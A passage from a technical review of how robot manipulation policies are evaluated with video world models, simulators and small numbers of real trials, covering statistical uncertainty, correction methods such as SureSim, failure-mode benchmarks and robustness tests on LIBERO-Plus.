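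These are encouraging results, but the correlation of 0.86 rests on very few points. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval of a correlation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With four points, one for each kind of change, this gives an interval from about −0.6 to nearly 1. The interval would still include zero with a fifth point for nominal scenes. The MMRV of 0.06 also means that the predicted order wasn't perfect. If only two of the four conditions were swapped, their real success rates differed by 12 percentage points. The swapped pair may be the two toy sizes, since the study doesn't say which of them lowered success more.

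Each of the five tasks had only one new object, so the effect of the teacup, for example, can't be separated from the difficulty of its task. The physical scenes only approximate the edited images. If the real toy polar bear is slightly larger than the one in the image, or sits closer to the bowl, some of the disagreement between predicted and real results comes from that mismatch rather than from the simulator. Google DeepMind built the policies and the simulator and also ran the real trials. All eight policies are versions of one model, so a simulator that can rank them may not do as well with policies from another laboratory.

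### What 20, 70 and 1,000 trials can show

The real success rates are themselves estimates. A Clopper–Pearson interval, the kind behind NVIDIA's figures for RoboLab, shows how uncertain they are. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the ends of the 95% interval, $p_L$ and $p_U$, are the success rates that satisfy

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

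At the lower end, a result at least as good as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance. At the upper end, the same is true of a result at least as bad. For an observed success rate of 60%, the intervals are:

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| 70 | 42 | 48% to 72% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 57% to 63% |

Twenty trials are too few to show whether this policy succeeds more often than it fails, or to rank policies reliably. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 60% and 50%, and each gets 20 real trials. The worse policy will come out ahead about one time in five, and the two will tie about one time in ten. When the worse policy comes out ahead, a perfect world model will appear to have ranked them wrongly.

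More simulated rollouts reduce uncertainty only in the predicted rates, so they don't solve this problem. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares 50 simulated rollouts per policy with 20 real ones, so most of the uncertainty comes from the real rollouts. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) evaluates three policies with five real rollouts of each per task. It averages partial progress, which keeps more information than counting successes, but five rollouts are still very few.

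If the Veo study used one real trial for each nominal combination, that accounts for 640 trials. The remaining 960 or so would give about 48 trials per policy for each kind of change, if the researchers divided them evenly. At a success rate of 50%, 48 trials give an interval from about 35% to 65%. If two policies truly succeed with new objects 5% and 10% of the time, the standard error of the measured difference is about five points, as large as the difference. It would therefore be hard to show that even a perfect simulator could rank such policies.

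### A high correlation with the wrong success rates

Later studies report higher correlations for other world models. *PrimeSim* (2026) uses a physics simulator as its reference, while *ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) use real robots.

| Study | What it compares | Pearson correlation | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo study, changed scenes | One policy under different kinds of change | 0.86 | Predicted rates too low |
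| *PlayWorld* | Policies with varied training and tasks | 0.88 | 20 real trials per policy |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of policy and task | 0.95 | Predicted rates too high for weak policies |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 real sessions each | 0.983 | Replays recorded movements |
| *PrimeSim* | Eight policies, 300 starting scenes each | 0.99 | No real robot |

The six-policy comparison, with 540 sessions, is the largest real-robot check here from outside Google DeepMind. Its MMRV is only 0.002. However, the world model received the movements each policy had made on the real robot and only had to predict their outcome. The policy never reacted to a generated image, so this is an easier test than a closed-loop one.

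A high correlation can hide large errors in predicted success rates. The world model that *PrimeSim* uses for comparison had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the physics simulator, but it underestimated the three strongest policies. They succeeded 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0% of the time, while the world model predicted 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, ranking the best of the three last. A tester who relied on these predictions would choose the 82.0% policy, which is only three points below the best, but would underestimate its success rate by 12.7 points. PrimeSim itself ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points.

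*ProWorld* fits a line to its real and predicted success rates, in per cent:

$$\hat{R} = 0.82\,R + 10.53$$

By this line, a policy with a real success rate of 10% has a predicted rate of 19%, while one with a real rate of 90% has a predicted rate of 84%. An earlier version of the model, trained without recordings of failures, would have predicted 26% for the 10% policy. Adding the failures reduced that error from 16 percentage points to 9 but raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95.

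The direction of the error also differs between world models. The Veo predictions were too low, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* made the tasks look easier than they were. A tester therefore can't apply a correction from another study, such as adding ten points. Even when the average success rate is correct, the predicted outcomes of individual rollouts may be wrong.

### GeniWorld and GigaWorld-1 in changed scenes

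Most of these checks use scenes much like those in the training data. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also tested their world model, *GeniWorld*, with visual distractions on the table. They collected training demonstrations only at a clean table, with a two-armed robot that moved a bowl, folded a towel, placed a mug and opened a drawer. They then ran versions of the VLA $\pi_0$ in GeniWorld and on the robot, starting from the same image in both, and people judged the outcomes.

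GeniWorld's predicted success had a strong positive correlation with real success, even with added distractions. Ctrl-World did worse in the same test because the distractions severely corrupted its videos of the robot handling the object. GeniWorld receives a rendered picture of the arm's commanded movement instead of a list of numbers, which may help it distinguish the arm from an unfamiliar scene. But the correlation is across tasks, with and without distractions, so it shows that GeniWorld can predict which tasks are difficult. It may still be poor at choosing between two similar policies.

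Gu and colleagues also measured real-world success under several kinds of change, with 20 trials per task, after training $\pi_0$ on only 25 demonstrations of each task. The policy succeeded in 72.5% of trials under the usual conditions, 37.5% with objects in new positions, 33.8% with added objects, 30.0% with an unfamiliar version of the target, and 30.0% with different lighting. Added objects did much more harm than the Veo results would suggest. Each average covers 80 trials, so the four changed conditions are too close to rank with confidence, but all are far below the usual rate. The order in which changes harm one policy may not hold for another.

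Another experiment tests the generated videos indirectly, by using them as training data. Gu and colleagues edited first images, generated new demonstrations from them in GeniWorld and added these to the training data, along with generated demonstrations in which only the objects' positions varied. Average real-world success across the five settings rose from 40.8% to 69.0%, and success with added objects rose from 33.8% to 72.5%. The videos must have been realistic enough to improve the policy. The success rates they predict may still be inaccurate, because predicting whether a particular policy will succeed requires more than showing a good way to do the task, which is all a training video has to do.

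For GigaWorld-1, Ma and colleagues show individual examples of changed scenes instead of success rates. The shapes the world model generates stay stable when the container's colour, the food inside it or the table's surface changes. The model can also show the robot spilling the food in an unfamiliar scene, so it doesn't turn every attempt into a success. The examples don't establish how often it depicts such failures correctly.

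Ma and colleagues compared predicted success rates with a real robot's on four tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and pouring fries into a box. GigaWorld-1's predictions were closer to the real rates than those of three entries from a public competition, which often overestimated success. Those comparisons didn't vary aspects of the scene separately, so they can't show whether GigaWorld-1 would correctly rank the effects of a red cloth and a new object.

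### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A tester can use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called SureSim. The tester draws many scenes at random, simulates all of them and runs a small random subset on the real robot. The tester then compares the real and simulated results in that subset to see how far off the simulator is.

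Let $Y_i$ be the real result in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one. With $n$ paired scenes and $N$ additional simulated ones, the simplest version of the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{many simulated trials}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In another 50 scenes, the tester has both a simulated and a real result:

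| | Simulation shows success | Simulation shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 21 | 9 |
| Robot fails | 1 | 19 |

The policy succeeded in 60% of the paired scenes on the real robot and 44% in simulation, so the correction is 16 points and the final estimate is 56%. This is lower than the 60% from the real trials alone because the paired scenes happened to be slightly easy. In simulation, the policy did better in them than in the other 1,000 scenes.

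The correction also makes the estimate more precise. The difference $Y_i - f_i$ has a variance of 0.174, compared with 0.24 for the real results, so the standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.174}{50} + \frac{0.24}{1000}} \approx 0.061 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.24}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

Without simulation, matching the smaller error would take about 64 real trials instead of 50. Another million simulated trials would barely reduce the error further, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 paired scenes.

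Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a physics simulator and a real arm that picked up about 120 different objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Their confidence intervals are valid for small samples, unlike the simple standard errors above. Each test used 60 paired results.

| Policy | Correlation between paired results | Variance of real results | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
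|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained only on a tomato | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The method saves trials only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. In the last row, the simulator's mean score was close to the robot's (0.93 against 0.98). But $\pi_0$ handled almost every object, and the simulator couldn't predict which few would cause trouble, so subtracting its results only added noise.

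The correlation in this table is measured across scenes for a single policy. It can be low even when the same simulator ranks policies almost perfectly, so a tester can't use the Pearson values of 0.9 and above from other studies to estimate how many real trials SureSim would save. That estimate requires paired trials with the policy being tested.

Pairing real and simulated trials carefully raises that correlation. A policy can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position, because a centimetre's difference in position or a different random seed can change its movements. Badithela and colleagues used the same seed in both environments. For each real starting position, they also simulated 20 positions within a 2 cm square and averaged the results. A tester could do something similar with a video world model, although generating 20 videos per scene would take a lot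 of compute. Badithela and colleagues leave tests with video models to future work.

### When a nominal correction fails in a changed scene

It would be convenient to measure the correction once, in nominal scenes, and then apply it to every red cloth and pink brush. SureSim doesn't permit this. Its guarantee requires the paired scenes to be a random sample from the same range of scenes as the simulated ones. If $b_{\text{nom}}$ is the average difference between real and simulated success in nominal scenes, and $b_{\text{new}}$ is the difference in changed scenes, borrowing the nominal correction leaves an error of

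$$b_{\text{nom}} - b_{\text{new}}$$

which further simulation can't reduce.

In the earlier example, the policy really succeeds 60% of the time with both the banana and the brush, but the world model predicted 54% and 36%. Adding the six-point gap from the nominal scenes would raise the brush prediction to 42%, and scaling by the nominal ratio would raise it to 40%. Both are still far below 60% and would wrongly make it look as if the policy has trouble with the brush.

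World models become less accurate in changed scenes. Gu and colleagues trained several on clean simulated tables and had them predict recorded movements on both clean and randomised tables. On the randomised tables, GeniWorld's image error, measured by LPIPS, rose from 0.055 to 0.144, and Ctrl-World's rose from 0.165 to 0.285. This is a good reason to expect that predictions in changed scenes will need a different correction, although a less accurate image doesn't always lead to a wrong predicted outcome.

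The SureSim experiments only approximate the requirement. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so Badithela and colleagues took most of their additional simulated objects from a separate library. They removed library objects with no counterpart among the real ones, such as plates. For $\pi_0$ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones, so the library objects may have been somewhat harder.

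The safest approach is to run paired trials under each kind of change that matters, but this takes many trials. Splitting 60 paired trials over four kinds of change leaves only 15 for each, and nine successes in 15 give an interval from 32% to 84%. If the tester only needs the overall success rate at one site, drawing scenes in the proportions expected there and running paired trials on a random sample of them is more efficient. That gives a valid correction for the site as a whole, but not for the red cloth or the brush separately.

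Badithela and colleagues suggest that future methods could run more real trials in the scenes where the simulator is least accurate. Correcting the simulator's predictions is hardest for hazardous scenes, because the paired trials have to use props such as a dummy hand, and the correction may not hold for what the props represent.

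## How video world models misreport failures

If a gripper closes a centimetre to one side of a cup, the cup stays on the table, but a video world model may show the cup rising with the gripper. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this error to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *PlayWorld*, such false successes were the most common fault of world models trained on human-collected data.

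### Why a missed grasp can look like a lift

A world model learns which images usually follow which commands. In demonstrations, a lifted object nearly always follows a closing gripper, because the operator has lined the gripper up first. If the model can't make out the gripper's misalignment $m$, it can only learn the average over the misalignments in its training data:

$$p(\text{lift}\mid\text{close}) = \sum_m p(\text{lift}\mid\text{close},\, m)\; p_{\text{demo}}(m)$$

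Suppose 98% of the grasps in the demonstrations succeed. The model then generates a successful lift about 98% of the time, whichever policy is in control. If the policy actually grasps the banana in 60% of attempts and the pink brush in 20%, the videos show about 98% for both. They overstate both success rates and don't show the 40-point difference that a stress test is meant to find.

Even a model that can detect the misalignment needs training examples of what happens next. *PlayWorld* plotted its training images by similarity, and the images that people had collected clustered tightly and mostly showed successful moments. When a type of contact was rare in their training data, the models tended to predict a familiar outcome or produce unrealistic motion.

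### Comparing the failures themselves

Two rollouts can fail for different reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a cloth in a basket. In the reference environment it picks up the cloth and drops it, while in the generated video it tries to pick up the basket. A comparison of success rates counts this as agreement, but an engineer who trusted the video would work on how the policy chooses its target when the real fault is its grip.

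The benchmark therefore has three tests. The first compares why the policy fails, the second compares at which stage of the task it fails, and the third looks for failure boundaries. For the first two, Zhang and colleagues ran each policy 50 times per task in the reference environment, then again in each world model from the same first image, robot pose and instruction.

| Reference environment | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference rollouts | World models |
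|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, one simulated arm | 10 | 3 | 1,500 | 6 |
| RoboTwin, two simulated arms | 20 | 5 | 5,000 | 7 |
| G1, a real humanoid robot | 2 | 4 | 400 | 6 |

The seven world models are Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0, A2World, DW05 and BWM. The researchers fine-tuned each for 60,000 steps on expert data, which encourages false successes. Two vision-language models judged the generated videos, and a person settled their disagreements. Two experts then labelled the reason and stage of every failure.

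Policies don't behave identically every time, so some disagreement would remain even with a perfect world model. To measure this disagreement, Zhang and colleagues ran the policies a second time in both simulators and compared the two sets of reference rollouts. They also extended 3,500 failed RoboTwin videos to check whether the time limit had cut off slow successes, and only 17 turned into successes.

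### The wrong reason at the wrong stage

The benchmark divides failures into planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object or doing the steps in the wrong order, and execution failures, such as missing a grasp. If $f_{\text{ref}}(c)$ and $f_{\text{wm}}(c)$ are the shares of all rollouts that end in failure type $c$ in the reference environment and the world model, the error for one policy on one task is

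$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\big|f_{\text{ref}}(c)-f_{\text{wm}}(c)\big|$$

| RoboTwin result | Repeated reference rollouts | Seven world models |
|---|---|---|
| Error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.942 | −0.307 to 0.597 |
| Correlation of failure stages across policies | 0.903 | −0.123 to 0.095 |

DW05 had the best correlation for success rates, 0.597, but only 0.052 for failure stages, so it gave some guidance on which policy was better but almost none on where each one failed. These tests used RoboTwin's clean setting, so the errors occurred without any new background, lighting or clutter.

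In one task, the robot has to arrange three blocks by size. FastWAM, the policy that led the clean RoboTwin leaderboard, failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference rollouts and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's rollouts, these figures were 6% and 46%. The absolute differences across all eight stages total 112 percentage points, although the overall failure rates are similar, at 88% and 76%. DreamDojo shifted the main failure from grasping to placing for all five policies, as one would expect if it turned missed grasps into lifts. BWM matched FastWAM's 66% grasping failure rate exactly, and its differences total only 28 points.

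The errors were smaller on the G1, which swept up trash and put clothes in a basket. GE-Sim and A2World were off by about nine points on how often each type of failure occurred. That is encouraging because the reference was a real robot, but there were only two tasks, and the real rollouts weren't repeated, so it's unclear how much of the error was chance. A good result on one task also didn't carry over to the other, as A2World's correlation for failure types across the four policy versions was 0.51 for sweeping and −0.21 for clothes.

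### A bottle turned by 20 degrees

To find failure boundaries, Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step in simulation. In each simulator, they chose 60 pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. With only ten runs per step, some pairs will differ that much by chance. The researchers therefore ran the policy ten more times at each step in every chosen pair and used only the new results.

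They then ran the same policy ten times at each end in every world model and asked two questions. Does the model show a change in the right direction, and how far off is its size? For the second, they computed

$$\big|\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_{\text{wm}}\big|$$

where $\Delta$ is the success rate at one end of the pair minus the rate at the other.

On RoboTwin, the best world model for each kind of change got the direction right in 68.5% of cases for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. Repeated reference rollouts agreed in 95% to 100% of cases. No model was best for all three kinds of change. Ctrl-World was the best for size but was right only 35.9% of the time for orientation, so a tester who checked it only on resized objects would trust it too much on rotated ones.

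In one RoboTwin task, a VLA called LingBot-VLA-v2 has to adjust a bottle. With the bottle turned to −60°, the policy succeeded in every simulated rollout. At −80° it failed in every one, a fall of 100 points. Four of the seven world models showed its success rising, and one showed no change. A2World and GE-Sim showed a fall, but of only 20 points, so they were still wrong by

$$|1.00 - 0.20| = 0.80$$

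or 80 percentage points. The benchmark counts both as having the direction right. A tester who saw only their videos would have little reason to act, though. With ten rollouts at each angle, a fall from 80% to 60% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} = 0.20$$

so it could easily be chance.

The bottle is an extreme case of a common error. The world model understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons on RoboTwin (seven models on 60 pairs each). The comparisons aren't independent, because all seven models face the same 60 pairs. The count is also somewhat harsh, because no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%, so any error there counts as an understatement. But ordinary noise doesn't explain errors this large. The average error in the size of the change was between 46 and 72 points, compared with at most two points for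 repeated reference rollouts.

### Checking the scenes that look safe

Generated tests are supposed to show where real trials are most needed. A tester might generate a hundred scenes and run the ten with the lowest predicted success on the real robot. If the world model makes the bottle at −80° look no harder than at −60°, the tester won't try that scene on the robot. The real trials can expose false alarms, but not failures that the video missed in the scenes left out.

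Some real trials should therefore go to scenes that look safe, chosen at random. Suppose one in ten of these scenes hides a collapse as complete as the bottle's. Running the robot once in each of 22 of them gives a

$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 90\%$$

chance of meeting at least one. Milder drops would take many more trials. When the tester already suspects a particular change, such as a turned bottle, it is more efficient to run the robot at a few angles first and see whether the world model reproduces the result.

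### Too optimistic or too pessimistic

A bias towards success in the training data doesn't always make the predicted success rate too high.

| World model | Test | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 240 RoboTwin rollouts, with recorded movements | 5.4 points too high |
| DreamTrue | The same 240 | 0.4 points too high |
| Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* | Three tasks on a real robot | Too high |
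| Veo (Robotics) | Real robots | Too low |
| DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim | Putting a book in a caddy on LIBERO, at two angles | 0% at both, where the simulator gave 100% and 70% |

Li and colleagues give enough detail to show what lies behind the first two rows. Four VLAs performed three tasks in the simulator, with normal or randomised surface textures, and each world model then had to show the outcome of the same movements. The policies failed in 144 of the 240 rollouts, and Ctrl-World showed 26 of those failures as successes. It also showed 13 of the 96 successes as failures. The average error counts only the difference,

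$$\frac{26 - 13}{240} = 5.4 \text{ points}$$

although 39 outcomes were wrong. A split as uneven as 26 to 13 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence for a general optimism in this test is modest. DreamTrue had 12 false successes and 11 false failures. Its average is almost perfect because the two kinds of error cancel out, not because it made none.

DreamDojo erred much further in the other direction on LIBERO, overstating failures. In a task that starts with picking up a can of soup, the three policies failed at that first grasp in 18%, 36% and 26% of the simulated rollouts, but in 100%, 100% and 98% of DreamDojo's videos.

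One reason for such pessimism is that generated objects fall apart. *Persistent Robot World Models* shows a bowl dissolving into a shapeless blob within seconds, and a robot can't put a blob on a plate. This error works against the false lifts. Suppose a world model turns a share $u$ of real failures into successes, then spoils a share $v$ of all successful videos by losing the object. A true success rate $s$ becomes

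$$\hat{s} = (1-v)\,\big[s + u\,(1-s)\big]$$

With $s = 50\%$ and $u = 40\%$, the predicted rate is 67% for a short task where 5% of the videos are spoiled, and 35% for a long task where half are. The same model can therefore overestimate the rate for one task and underestimate it for another.

Both errors shrink the drop that a stress test is looking for. If a change of scene lowers true success by $\Delta$, the predicted drop is

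$$\hat{\Delta} = (1-v)(1-u)\,\Delta$$

In the long task, a real fall in success from 100% to 0% would appear as a fall from 50% to 20%. This estimate assumes the same error rates in both scenes, so it can't by itself explain why four world models showed success rising when the bottle turned. Either the error rates differed between the scenes, or the rise came from chance in the ten rollouts.

*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.870 between its world model's predictions and real success, but this does not show whether the predictions tend to be too high or too low.

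Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark, MiraBench, which tests world models for over-optimism by giving them actions that ought to fail. It tests whether a model can show a miss, but not how a policy would react to one, because it doesn't run a policy in a closed loop.

### Letting the robot play

The most direct remedy is to train on more failures. In *PlayWorld*, a vision-language model looks at the table and proposes a task, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a VLA attempts it. The system deliberately words the tasks in unusual ways, which makes the VLA's behaviour more varied. When an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the system tells the robot to bring it back. The robot can run unsupervised for up to eight hours, during which it misses objects, drops them and knocks them over.

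The researchers tested the resulting world models on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies, replaying the recorded movements and measuring the image error with LPIPS. With six hours of training data in each case, replacing demonstrations with robot play lowered the error on missed grasps by about 18%, from 0.080 to 0.066. The error on successful grasps fell only from 0.084 to 0.082. The improvement was mostly in the failures, which the demonstrations had hardly covered. With 30 hours of play, the error fell further, to 0.064 on missed grasps and 0.071 on successful ones.

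The predicted mix of failures also broadly matched the real one for several policies. That mix is closer to what WorldFailBench measures than a success rate is. As the researchers added more kinds of objects to the training data, the image error on unseen fruit fell from 0.099 to 0.071, which is promising for edited scenes with a new target.

More varied training data isn't enough by itself. World models trained on human play, in which an operator moved the objects around freely, gave the worst predictions of policy success, and their videos were often blurry. *PlayWorld* suggests that this may be because people's play differs too much from the way policies behave. A VLA's own clumsy attempts are closer to the failures a tester wants to predict.

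False successes are also harmful when a policy trains inside the world model, because the policy can learn to exploit them. In one experiment, fine-tuning inside a model trained only on demonstrations lowered a policy's real success rate. Fine-tuning inside the play-trained model improved real success by up to 65%.

### Correcting impossible outcomes

DreamTrue broadens the training without any new robot recordings. Li and colleagues take a recorded movement, shift its end point so that the gripper may miss, and have the world model generate the result. No real video of the altered movement exists, but people can still see that something is wrong when an object rises without being held or stays in the air after the gripper lets go.

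The researchers had people mark such faults in about 45,000 videos and trained a vision-language model to recognise them. They then used its scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the world model less likely to generate videos with visible faults. Of 160 test videos with altered movements, 77 (48.12%) contained an implausible interaction before this step and 10 (6.25%) did afterwards. The judges didn't know which model had made each video.

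The improvement is large, but the final result isn't clearly better than that of an existing model, GE-Sim 2.0, which had faults in only 12 of the same 160 cases. A plausible video can also be wrong. If the video shows the gripper cleanly missing the cup when the real gripper would have caught its edge, there is no visible fault for the reward model to detect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may also accept a physically incorrect outcome when the gripper hides the object.

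On the 240 RoboTwin rollouts, which are a better test of outcomes, DreamTrue had less than half as many false successes as Ctrl-World. However, the two models differ in more than this training step, and DreamTrue had also learned from RoboTwin recordings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the altered movements.

### Practising on long rollouts

A world model normally learns to predict from real past images, but in a long rollout it has to continue from images it generated itself. *Persistent Robot World Models* describes a way to train Ctrl-World for this. The model first generates up to nine clips in a row, so its errors accumulate, and then generates 16 different continuations from the same point. Reinforcement learning then makes the continuations closer to the real recording more likely.

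This lowered the LPIPS error over 11-second rollouts from 0.081 to 0.070 in the outside cameras and from 0.310 to 0.277 in the wrist camera. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new videos 80% of the time. The correlation with real policy results rose only slightly, from 0.796 to 0.822, while the MMRV fell from 0.053 to 0.006. With three tasks and three policies, correcting the order of one or two pairs could account for much of the drop in MMRV.

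This method mainly addresses objects that dissolve or drift. It adds few examples of missed grasps because it needs real recordings for comparison, and these come from DROID, a collection of human demonstrations. In the formula above, it lowers $v$ and barely changes $u$. A lower $v$ restores part of a missing drop but also raises the predicted success rate, which can make a model that already overestimates success overestimate it more.

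WorldFailBench includes neither *PlayWorld* nor DreamTrue, so its results can't show whether these remedies would have revealed the bottle's collapse.

### How high correlations can coexist with missed failures

The Veo study's correlation of 0.86 is compatible with the much weaker results in WorldFailBench because the studies measured different things in different models. Veo (Robotics) isn't among the seven models in WorldFailBench, and it was trained on a large collection of robot recordings with four camera views. In WorldFailBench, the policies received only one view. So did the world models on LIBERO, although Guo and colleagues had found that a wrist view helped Ctrl-World show contact correctly.

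The way a study combines its tasks also makes a great difference. Here is an invented example with two policies and two tasks:

| | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, policy A | 90% | 80% |
| Easy task, policy B | 80% | 90% |
| Hard task, policy A | 20% | 10% |
| Hard task, policy B | 10% | 20% |

The predictions rank the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, so the correlation within each task is −1. Across all four rows it is 0.96, because the world model predicts more success on the easy task than on the hard one. Zhang and colleagues remove this effect of task difficulty by calculating a correlation within each task and then averaging. DreamTrue's correlation of 0.964 comes from 24 points pooled across three tasks, so differences in difficulty may account for part of it.

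Some of the high figures also come from replayed movements, an easier test because the policy never reacts to the video. Jain and colleagues replay movements recorded on the real robot, and Li and colleagues replay movements from the simulator. WEAVER's training data also included 50 rollouts per task by the same kind of policy it was later used to evaluate, so the data probably contained that policy's typical failures.

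Finally, a comparison between kinds of change averages over many scenes, while a failure boundary depends on one. A world model may correctly show that new objects are harder than new tablecloths even if it misses the angle at which the robot can no longer handle one particular bottle. Testers can use the averaged correlation to decide which kind of change to study first, but to learn how far the bottle can turn, they need to check the world model's failure boundary on that task against the real robot or a trusted simulator.

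## What visual and semantic changes reveal about policies

Most of what researchers know about how policies respond to changed scenes comes from physics simulators rather than edited photographs or generated video. A script moves the camera, swaps a texture or rewrites the instruction, and the simulator renders the new scene and computes what happens in it. Missed grasps therefore don't turn into successful ones, and objects don't dissolve in the gripper, as they can in generated video.

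### Moving the camera or the arm

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered versions of simulated household tasks. Before settling on that set, Fei and colleagues tested its seven kinds of change on ten policies trained only on the unaltered tasks. On average, moving the camera lowered success rates by 62 percentage points, and starting the arm in a different pose lowered them by 60. The average drop was 40 points for sensor noise, about 30 each for lighting and object layout, 25 for rewritten instructions and 23 for new backgrounds.

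*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer policies on the finished benchmark, again without training them on altered scenes. The table combines success rates from the two studies. The last three columns show the runs that Wang and colleagues class as faithful to the official set-up.

| Change | $\pi_0$ | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
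| Camera | 13.8% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 44.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 75.1% | 38.4% | 72.0% |
| Instruction | 58.8% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 83.9% | 67.0% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 95.8% | 93.7% | 66.6% |
| Sensor noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 87.1% | 84.4% | 67.2% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 86.5% | 74.9% | 79.5% |

Lighting is nearly solved in this simulator, with an average of 95% across the six newer policies. The averages for the camera and the starting pose are still only 58% and 60%. (Wang and colleagues describe the starting-pose factor as a change in the robot's appearance or embodiment, but in LIBERO-Plus it changes the arm's joint angles.)

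Scores on the unaltered tasks (clean scores) did not predict how well policies handled these changes. $\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM all have clean scores between 96.5% and 97.9%. Across the six policies, the rank correlation between clean scores and average success under the non-language changes was −0.37. Six policies are too few to conclude that better clean scores go with worse robustness, but choosing a policy by its clean score wouldn't have worked.

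A little geometry helps explain why the camera and the starting pose matter so much. Let $u$ be the target's position in the picture, $g_C$ the rule that converts it into a position on the table for camera $C$, and $p$ the gripper's position. The gripper then has to move by

$$\Delta = g_C(u) - p$$

If the camera and the starting pose hardly vary in training, a policy can learn to go straight from $u$ to $\Delta$. This shortcut fails as soon as either one changes, while a lamp or a tablecloth leaves it intact. The errors are large, too. Turning a camera that is one metre from the table by 5° shifts the point at the centre of its picture by about

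$$1\ \text{m} \times \tan 5^\circ \approx 9\ \text{cm}$$

LIBERO-Plus turns the camera by up to 10° and can move it around the scene by 15° to 75°. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but that is hard to accept for a 75° move.

### The same average with opposite weaknesses

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026) describes w²VLA, a small VLA that receives the target's location and the skill to perform as separate signals. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus is 69.7%, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. Its success rate on the unaltered tasks is 88.6%, which falls by 1.6 points when the lighting changes, 1.1 when the background changes and 21.3 when the object layout changes. When the camera moves, it falls by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

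Which policy is better depends on the site. If the camera is bolted in place, w²VLA looks preferable because it averages 80% over the other six factors, against 74% for OpenVLA-OFT. If someone might knock the camera, OpenVLA-OFT is far safer, scoring 56.4% under camera changes against 9.8% for w²VLA. The overall score hides this difference because it combines all the test cases.

w²VLA collapsed because it had learned the shortcut from $u$ to $\Delta$ for one camera position. It receives the target's location as a heat map over the camera image, and it learns which arm movement goes with which part of the map. Recognition can't have been the main problem, because the simulator supplied the objects' true outlines in this test. The outlines were supplied because some LIBERO objects look nothing like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box).

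w²VLA did as well with rewritten instructions as with the original ones, but only because a separate planner had already turned each rewritten instruction into the same short command.

### Ignoring the instruction

A policy that ignores its instructions will also do well when a tester rephrases them. To test whether OpenVLA-OFT was ignoring its instructions, Fei and colleagues ran it without any. Its success rate barely changed on the LIBERO tasks that vary which object to pick up, and fell substantially only on long tasks with several steps.

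The researchers then named a different object in the same scene, for example replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", and changed the rule for success to match. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry on with the original task. In training, the scene's appearance alone had been enough to identify the task.

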